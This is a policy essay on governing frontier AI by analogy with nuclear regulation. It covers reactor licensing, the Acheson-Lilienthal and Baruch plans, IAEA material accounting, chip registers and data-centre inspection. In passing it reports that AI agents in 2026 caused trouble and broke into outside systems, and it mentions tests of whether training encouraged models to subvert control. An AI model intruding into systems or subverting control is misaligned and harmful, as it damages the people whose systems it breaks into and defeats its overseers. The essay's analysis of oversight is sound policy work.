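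The licensing scheme has to define which training runs it covers, and Belfield proposes starting at 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is out of date. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A regulator would do better to cover any company whose models reach a certain level on agreed tests, and to keep updating the tests.

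Reactors are easier to license in other ways too. A reactor's design changes little after it is built, and engineers know the main ways its cooling can fail, whereas AI companies alter models after release and connect them to new tools. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has noted that better surrounding software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, EconoTimes reports. The NRC also has numerical goals for reactor safety, including that a nearby resident's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than a thousandth of their risk from all other accidents. AI has no accepted equivalent, and METR and Anthropic could not fully agree on whether models had crossed a threshold that Anthropic itself had set.

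But nuclear regulators began without most of these measures. In the 1950s and 1960s they chose a "maximum credible accident", usually a break in a large pipe, and asked whether the plant could survive it. The first thorough estimate of accident probabilities, in 1975, showed that small leaks combined with human error were a greater danger. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of that study's summary in January 1979, two months before a small leak and human error led to the accident at Three Mile Island. The NRC adopted its numerical goals only in 1986, when about 100 reactors were already running.

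Nuclear regulators also required strong containment buildings, which could limit the harm from accidents they had failed to predict. The building at Three Mile Island held in most of the radioactive material, although its designers had mainly planned for a different kind of accident. The nearest substitute for AI is a set of limits that work even if nobody predicts the failure, such as restricted internet access during testing, gradual release and the ability to withdraw a model within hours. None of these helps once people have downloaded the model's weights, so a company should need approval before publishing them.

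For models that stay on company servers, Congress could license the company and let it decide on most updates itself, under a rule like the NRC's for changes to nuclear plants. The company would write and date an evaluation of each change, inspectors would check a sample of these evaluations, and only changes that made a listed danger more likely would need approval. Apollo's work at OpenAI already tests four safety claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert control, and a licence could require the company to prove claims like these. To keep small developers in business, the law should exempt those whose models are well behind the frontier.

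The NRC's rules for inspectors would need less adaptation for AI than its licence. Congress could adopt them almost word for word. Inspectors would have the same access as employees, could not own shares in AI companies, and would rotate regularly. Companies would have to pay inspection fees whatever the findings. METR's staff could train the first inspectors. The regulator would need the power to halt training runs as well as releases, because the agents that caused trouble in 2026 caused some of it before their models went on sale.

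## What to place under international control

A licence binds only the companies in the country that issues it. If Congress made American developers get approval before a large training run, a Chinese developer could still start one, and American companies would cite that in arguing against the licence. Governments faced the same problem with the atomic bomb in 1946. The first detailed American proposal was to bar every country from owning uranium mines or enrichment plants. The much less demanding system that was eventually adopted leaves the plants under national control and sends inspectors to check them.

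### A plan to own every dangerous plant

In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a government power company in Tennessee, chaired the group, and Oppenheimer was its leading physicist. They finished in under eight weeks, and their proposal became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan.

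Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, first considered a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors, but unanimously rejected it. By one estimate, a single gaseous diffusion plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of scientists and probably even students. They doubted that good people would take such dreary work. Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind, and could not search intelligently for a kind of factory they had never heard of. And as long as rival countries ran their own plants, each would suspect the others of cheating and so have a reason to cheat first.

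The 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, enrich the uranium, run the reactors that make plutonium, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do the rest under licence, including using radioactive tracers in medicine and running small research reactors and some power stations. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no country would be left far ahead if the scheme collapsed.

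The consultants' best idea in the Acheson-Lilienthal plan was to give inspectors a "red light" that needed no interpretation. Only the Authority could mine uranium, so any other mine would break the rules whatever its owner intended. Under a simple ban on bombs, an inspector who found a uranium mine would have to work out what the ore was for.

They were wrong about one technical point. They believed the Authority could "denature" both uranium-235 and plutonium by mixing in something that made them useless for bombs but still good for power. Diluting uranium-235 with uranium-238 does work, and ordinary reactor fuel relies on it, but nobody has found a practical equivalent for plutonium. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) therefore goes too far in calling denaturing impossible. The consultants had at least warned that the line between safe and dangerous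 activities would move, and that the Authority would have to keep redrawing it.

Under the plan, the United States would have given up its monopoly in stages. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan might cut the time a capable country needed to build a bomb from five years to four. The plan did not say when the United States would stop making bombs.

### What Baruch changed

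President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. On 14 June 1946 he told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), and then set out a harsher version of the proposal.

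The original plan relied more on openness and early warning than on punishment, according to an article by Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch made punishment central. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, the Australian foreign minister's cable home about the proposal, lists five offences, from possessing a bomb illegally to interfering with the Authority's work. Under his plan, Baruch would not let any country use its UN Security Council veto to escape a penalty. He also wanted an early survey of Soviet uranium, and he left more of the mining and refining to private companies.

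Baruch's attack on the veto lost a good deal of goodwill and would have achieved little. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, including by going to war, without a UN vote. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was vital, which made it hard for him to compromise.

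Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made the opposite proposal. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, each country would punish its own offenders, and the veto would stay. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would never have accepted this. On 30 December the commission adopted a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it.

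### Why the talks failed

Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks failed for several reasons, any of which might have been enough. After Hiroshima, Stalin committed himself to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials thought their lead would last. People in Washington joked that the Russians could not deliver a bomb in a suitcase because they did not know how to make a suitcase. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

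Stalin and American overconfidence were particular to the 1940s, but the order of the steps would be a problem in any such agreement. Wallace complained that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that Baruch wanted it to give up both before deciding whether to continue. Inspection was also dangerous for the Soviet Union, because inspectors thorough enough to reassure Washington would have learned the locations of Soviet plants, which American bombers could then target. Fear of such an attack was reasonable, since in 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving Moscow an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic sites bombed.

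A register of AI data centres would also be a list of targets. Some strategists already propose threatening to attack data centres to deter a rush to superintelligence. Governments will also have noticed that Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow in June 2025, while both plants were under international inspection.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have saved the talks. They think success needed very different circumstances, such as two sides with roughly equal forces. In one respect, AI in 2026 is closer to that balance than the bomb was in 1946, because neither the United States nor China would have to surrender a monopoly.

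Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND compare Baruch's failure with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which let five countries keep their weapons while the other members promised never to acquire any. According to Hatz's summary, they argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading further. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance in AI would look like.

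Such a balance may be hard to find. As Zaidi and Dafoe point out, a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can be sure of striking back after an attack, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more stops being useful. But Boudreaux and colleagues make this balance a condition for a broad treaty, and a narrower agreement may not need it. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline in 1963, well before they agreed to limit their arsenals.

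### How the IAEA checks nuclear material

The 1968 treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. The agency works in five steps:

1. The government declares what nuclear material it has, where it is, and how each plant that holds it is built.
2. Each plant's operator records every batch that arrives, leaves or changes form. About once a year the operator measures everything in stock.
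3. Inspectors seal containers that should stay shut and put cameras where somebody might remove material, which covers the time between visits.
4. Inspectors compare the plant's books with the government's reports, count items, measure a sample of them, and send some material to the agency's laboratory near Vienna.
5. The agency draws a conclusion about each country every year. If a government cannot explain a discrepancy, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council.

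Inspectors take the opening stock, add receipts, subtract shipments, and compare the result with what the operator measures at the end of the period. Suppose a plant starts the year with 40 kg of plutonium, receives 15 kg and ships 12 kg. It should have 43 kg. If it finds 42.4 kg, 0.6 kg is unaccounted for, perhaps because some has stuck to the pipes or the scales are slightly off.

The agency judges whether a gap matters by comparing it with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might make one bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20% or more). The missing 0.6 kg is less than a tenth of a significant quantity. In June 2025, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, which contained up to 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The agency aims to detect a diversion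 of material this close to bomb grade within about a month, because a country could turn it into a weapon within weeks.

Material accounting alone cannot safeguard a very large plant. Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. A 1% measurement error would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so the agency also needs cameras, its own instruments and inspectors on site at all times. The thresholds are open to argument, but they have been good enough to use for decades. The agency's threshold for plutonium, 8 kg, is higher than the 6 kg in the Nagasaki bomb, partly because it allows for losses in manufacture.

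The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons, including the United States and China, let the IAEA inspect only what they choose to offer. An "IAEA for AI" would need to inspect the United States and China above all, and the real IAEA cannot compel either country to accept inspections.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq and caught in North Korea

Before 1991, inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared and found nothing seriously wrong, but they did not check whether the declaration was complete. Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly with the electromagnetic process the Manhattan Project had used at Oak Ridge. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, the site the inspectors were visiting, in buildings they did not enter. They learned the scale of the program only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the Security Council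 gave them much wider powers.

The agency did better in 1992, when North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single batch. Inspectors' samples indicated several batches over three years, and American satellite photographs pointed to two hidden waste sites. When the agency asked to visit them, North Korea refused and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty. It suspended that decision and froze its reactor under a deal with the United States, but the deal broke down, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had given 13 years' warning, but other governments could not agree on how to use it.

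These cases led to stronger powers for the agency. It began to use satellite images, intelligence from member states, and cloth swipes that pick up traces of uranium too small to see. In 1997 its board approved a model Additional Protocol. A government that adopts it also declares its uranium mines, nuclear research and centrifuge workshops, and lets inspectors visit many more places at 24 hours' notice. More than 140 countries have the protocol in force, but it is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

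In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) call the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards "extraordinarily successful", with Iraq as the exception. That is a little generous, because an Iranian opposition group, not the agency, first revealed the Natanz plant in 2002, and Syria never declared the suspected reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. Still, President Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and today nine do. Inspectors deserve only part of the credit, since alliances and the cost of a bomb also held the number down.

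### CERN has no inspectors

Some people who want international cooperation on AI have in mind a laboratory like CERN, the particle physics center near Geneva that twelve European governments founded in 1954. Members pay roughly in proportion to the size of their economies and share machines that few could afford alone. CERN's convention forbids it from doing military work and requires it to publish its results, but gives it no power over anyone else's research.

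CERN works because its results are safe to publish and no company wants to build a giant collider. An international laboratory that trained frontier AI models would have to publish dangerous weights or abandon CERN's openness, and it would compete with companies that raise tens of billions of dollars at a time. A laboratory like CERN would be much better suited to the narrower job of developing the tools that inspectors would need, such as seals for chips. Scientists from rival countries could build these tools, try to break them, and publish what they found. Each government could then trust a device because its own engineers had tested it. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants wanted their Authority to do research for a related reason, to keep its inspectors from falling behind.

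### What governments and scholars propose for AI

Belfield's plan is the most detailed and starts with domestic regulation. An International AI Agency would check that each country's regulator was doing its job, much as the IAEA checks a government's accounts of its nuclear material. The agency would grow out of the existing network of national AI safety institutes, starting with joint model tests and ending with trial inspections of data centres. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, would stop countries from importing the most advanced chips unless the agency had certified their rules. Each chip would have a registered identity number, and auditors would check at random that chips were where their owners said.

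Supplying chips to countries that accept inspection gives them a reason to join, which the Baruch Plan hardly did. The offer works best on countries that must import chips and have no other source. It is weaker for the United States, which designs most of the chips, and for China, which makes some of its own and has spent years adapting to American export controls. Countries can also download strong Chinese models without accepting any inspection, whereas they could not simply copy the reactors that the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered its members.

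American policy has also moved away from trading chips for rules. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have limited chip exports to countries based partly on their security arrangements. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), the Trump administration rescinded it two days before it was due to take effect, saying it would have stifled innovation. China made a rival offer on 26 July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization to share technology and coordinate rules. The proposal resembles the IAEA's work of spreading nuclear technology more than its inspections. Many poorer countries may prefer it, since, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), only 39 countries host any public cloud data centres and only 30 have the kind of chips AI needs.

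Britain wants agreement on principles first. In a statement from his office on 30 November 2026, entitled *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham urged governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter reports that Burnham thinks the international principles should come before a British AI law.

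Belfield proposes the opposite order, and the nuclear record mostly supports it. The IAEA relies on national authorities that already keep accounts of nuclear material, and a British inspector could hardly ask to see records that British law did not require anyone to keep. The compact's section on incidents could still become useful quickly. A government can promise to tell another within days that an AI agent has broken into the other's systems, and the victim would often find out if it failed to do so.

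### Whether chips can stand in for uranium

Chips are the part of AI most like uranium, because they are physical objects that few companies can make. According to Hatz, Baker argued in a 2023 study of nuclear arms control that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as it is for nuclear treaties, if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods in advance. Belfield adds that each of the nuclear goods on one international control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

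By a rough calculation, the AI equivalent of a significant quantity is about 29,000 Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. That many chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in several proposals, in 100 days. Each H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves perhaps 40% of that in a real training run, which comes to about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations over the 100 days.

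Smugglers have already moved a sizable part of that. Gomes reports that American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of H100s and the similar H200s in about eight months, or roughly 5,300 chips at about $30,000 each. Those chips could do about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, more than the 10²⁵ at which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risks. A register of chips would also have Rokkasho's problem, because if the world held three million H100s, losing track of 1% would be enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations.

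| | Bomb material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Can an instrument find it? | Yes, even from tiny traces | No, inspectors must look for buildings and power use |
| How much matters? | 8 kg or 25 kg, unchanged for decades | About 29,000 H100s for a 10²⁶ run, but fewer each year for the same ability |
| Does the finished product contain it? | Yes, every bomb needs its own | No, a copied model runs on far fewer chips than trained it |

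Satellites can easily find the largest data centres, but 29,000 H100s are harder to distinguish because they draw only about 40 megawatts, the same as many ordinary data centres. The number of chips needed for dangerous uses is also falling. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for some dangerous ability by two-thirds a year, a country that needs 29,000 H100s today would need fewer than 10,000 after one year and about 3,200 after two.

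A treaty limit of 10²⁶ operations would already have failed to cover most of the Claude models of 2026. In the December post that disclosed this, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in models' abilities in recent years. This weakens Belfield's proposals by his own test.

But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Companies need it to run thousands of experiments and to operate trained models, so a developer's total stock of chips is a better guide to what it can do in the coming year than the size of its latest training run. A treaty should therefore count chips and data centres, and treat the size of a training run as one indicator among several.

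### The critics and the 1963 inspection dispute

Most of those who wanted an IAEA for AI in 2023 worked on AI, and many of those who advised against it were experts on nuclear weapons, according to an essay from the foreign policy centre CIRSD. Afina and Lewis, writing for the London think tank Chatham House, objected mainly that there was no hard scientific evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe, and that nobody could contain software the way inspectors contain plutonium. They preferred something like the US Food and Drug Administration to approve products, with an international panel to assess the evidence.

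The first objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now. AI agents have since broken into outside systems, and AI has found weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on, though neither amounts to a threat to humanity. The second objection holds for models that anyone can download, but not for those that still need a large data centre. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) makes this distinction. A nuclear-style regime may suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to obtain and tied to equipment that somebody can monitor, while AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain needs rules closer to those on genetic engineering.

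Daley (2026) makes a newer criticism in *Proving the Negative*, accepting that inspectors can watch data centres but asking what else they would learn. The paper begins with the talks on banning nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, because instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Each government based its number on how much doubt it would tolerate and how much spying it feared, not on a scientist's calculation. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests.

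Daley applies this to an imagined agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a set size in advance. Records detailed enough to expose a secret run could also reveal how a company trains its models. If the two sides blur the records, doubt remains, and opponents at home will use that doubt to demand more inspection. Better tools for analysing the records make both problems worse because they catch more cheating and extract more secrets. Daley concludes that solving one part of the verification problem can make another worse.

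The argument is sound, but a later treaty suggests the difficulty has limits. From 1988, under the agreement that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and Soviet inspectors lived outside one in Utah. They could examine any vehicle leaving the gate that was big enough to hold a banned missile, but not wander around the factory. Inspectors at a chip plant could likewise count the chips that leave without seeing the designs. The leading plants are in Taiwan, which China claims as its own, so even the wording of a Chinese inspector's visa would be politically sensitive.

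Daley also points out that a government that expects a small lead to become a permanent advantage has no reason to give warning. An agreement on warning is plausible only while both sides expect the race to stay close. This is a reason to negotiate now, before either side thinks it is about to win.

### What the United States and China could agree first

Proposing an international owner for AI would be a mistake, because the US government would first have to take the technology from companies worth trillions of dollars. A cap on training compute would be easier to negotiate but would soon be out of date.

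The two governments could start by declaring every data centre above an agreed size and the number of advanced chips in it. They should borrow the "red light" from the Acheson-Lilienthal plan and treat a large undeclared data centre as a violation in itself, so inspectors would not have to prove what its chips were doing. To avoid Baruch's mistake over the order of steps, both countries would hand over their lists on the same day and admit the same number of inspectors. A joint technical group would revise the size threshold every six months. If the group failed to agree, the old threshold would lapse, which would give both sides a reason to keep the threshold current.

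This would make a sudden secret expansion harder and give both sides some practice at inspection before they tried to limit anything, though it would not stop either country from building a dangerous model. The two countries should also agree in advance on what each may do if the other refuses a visit. In North Korea, inspectors found the discrepancy within months, but the governments they reported to had no agreed response.
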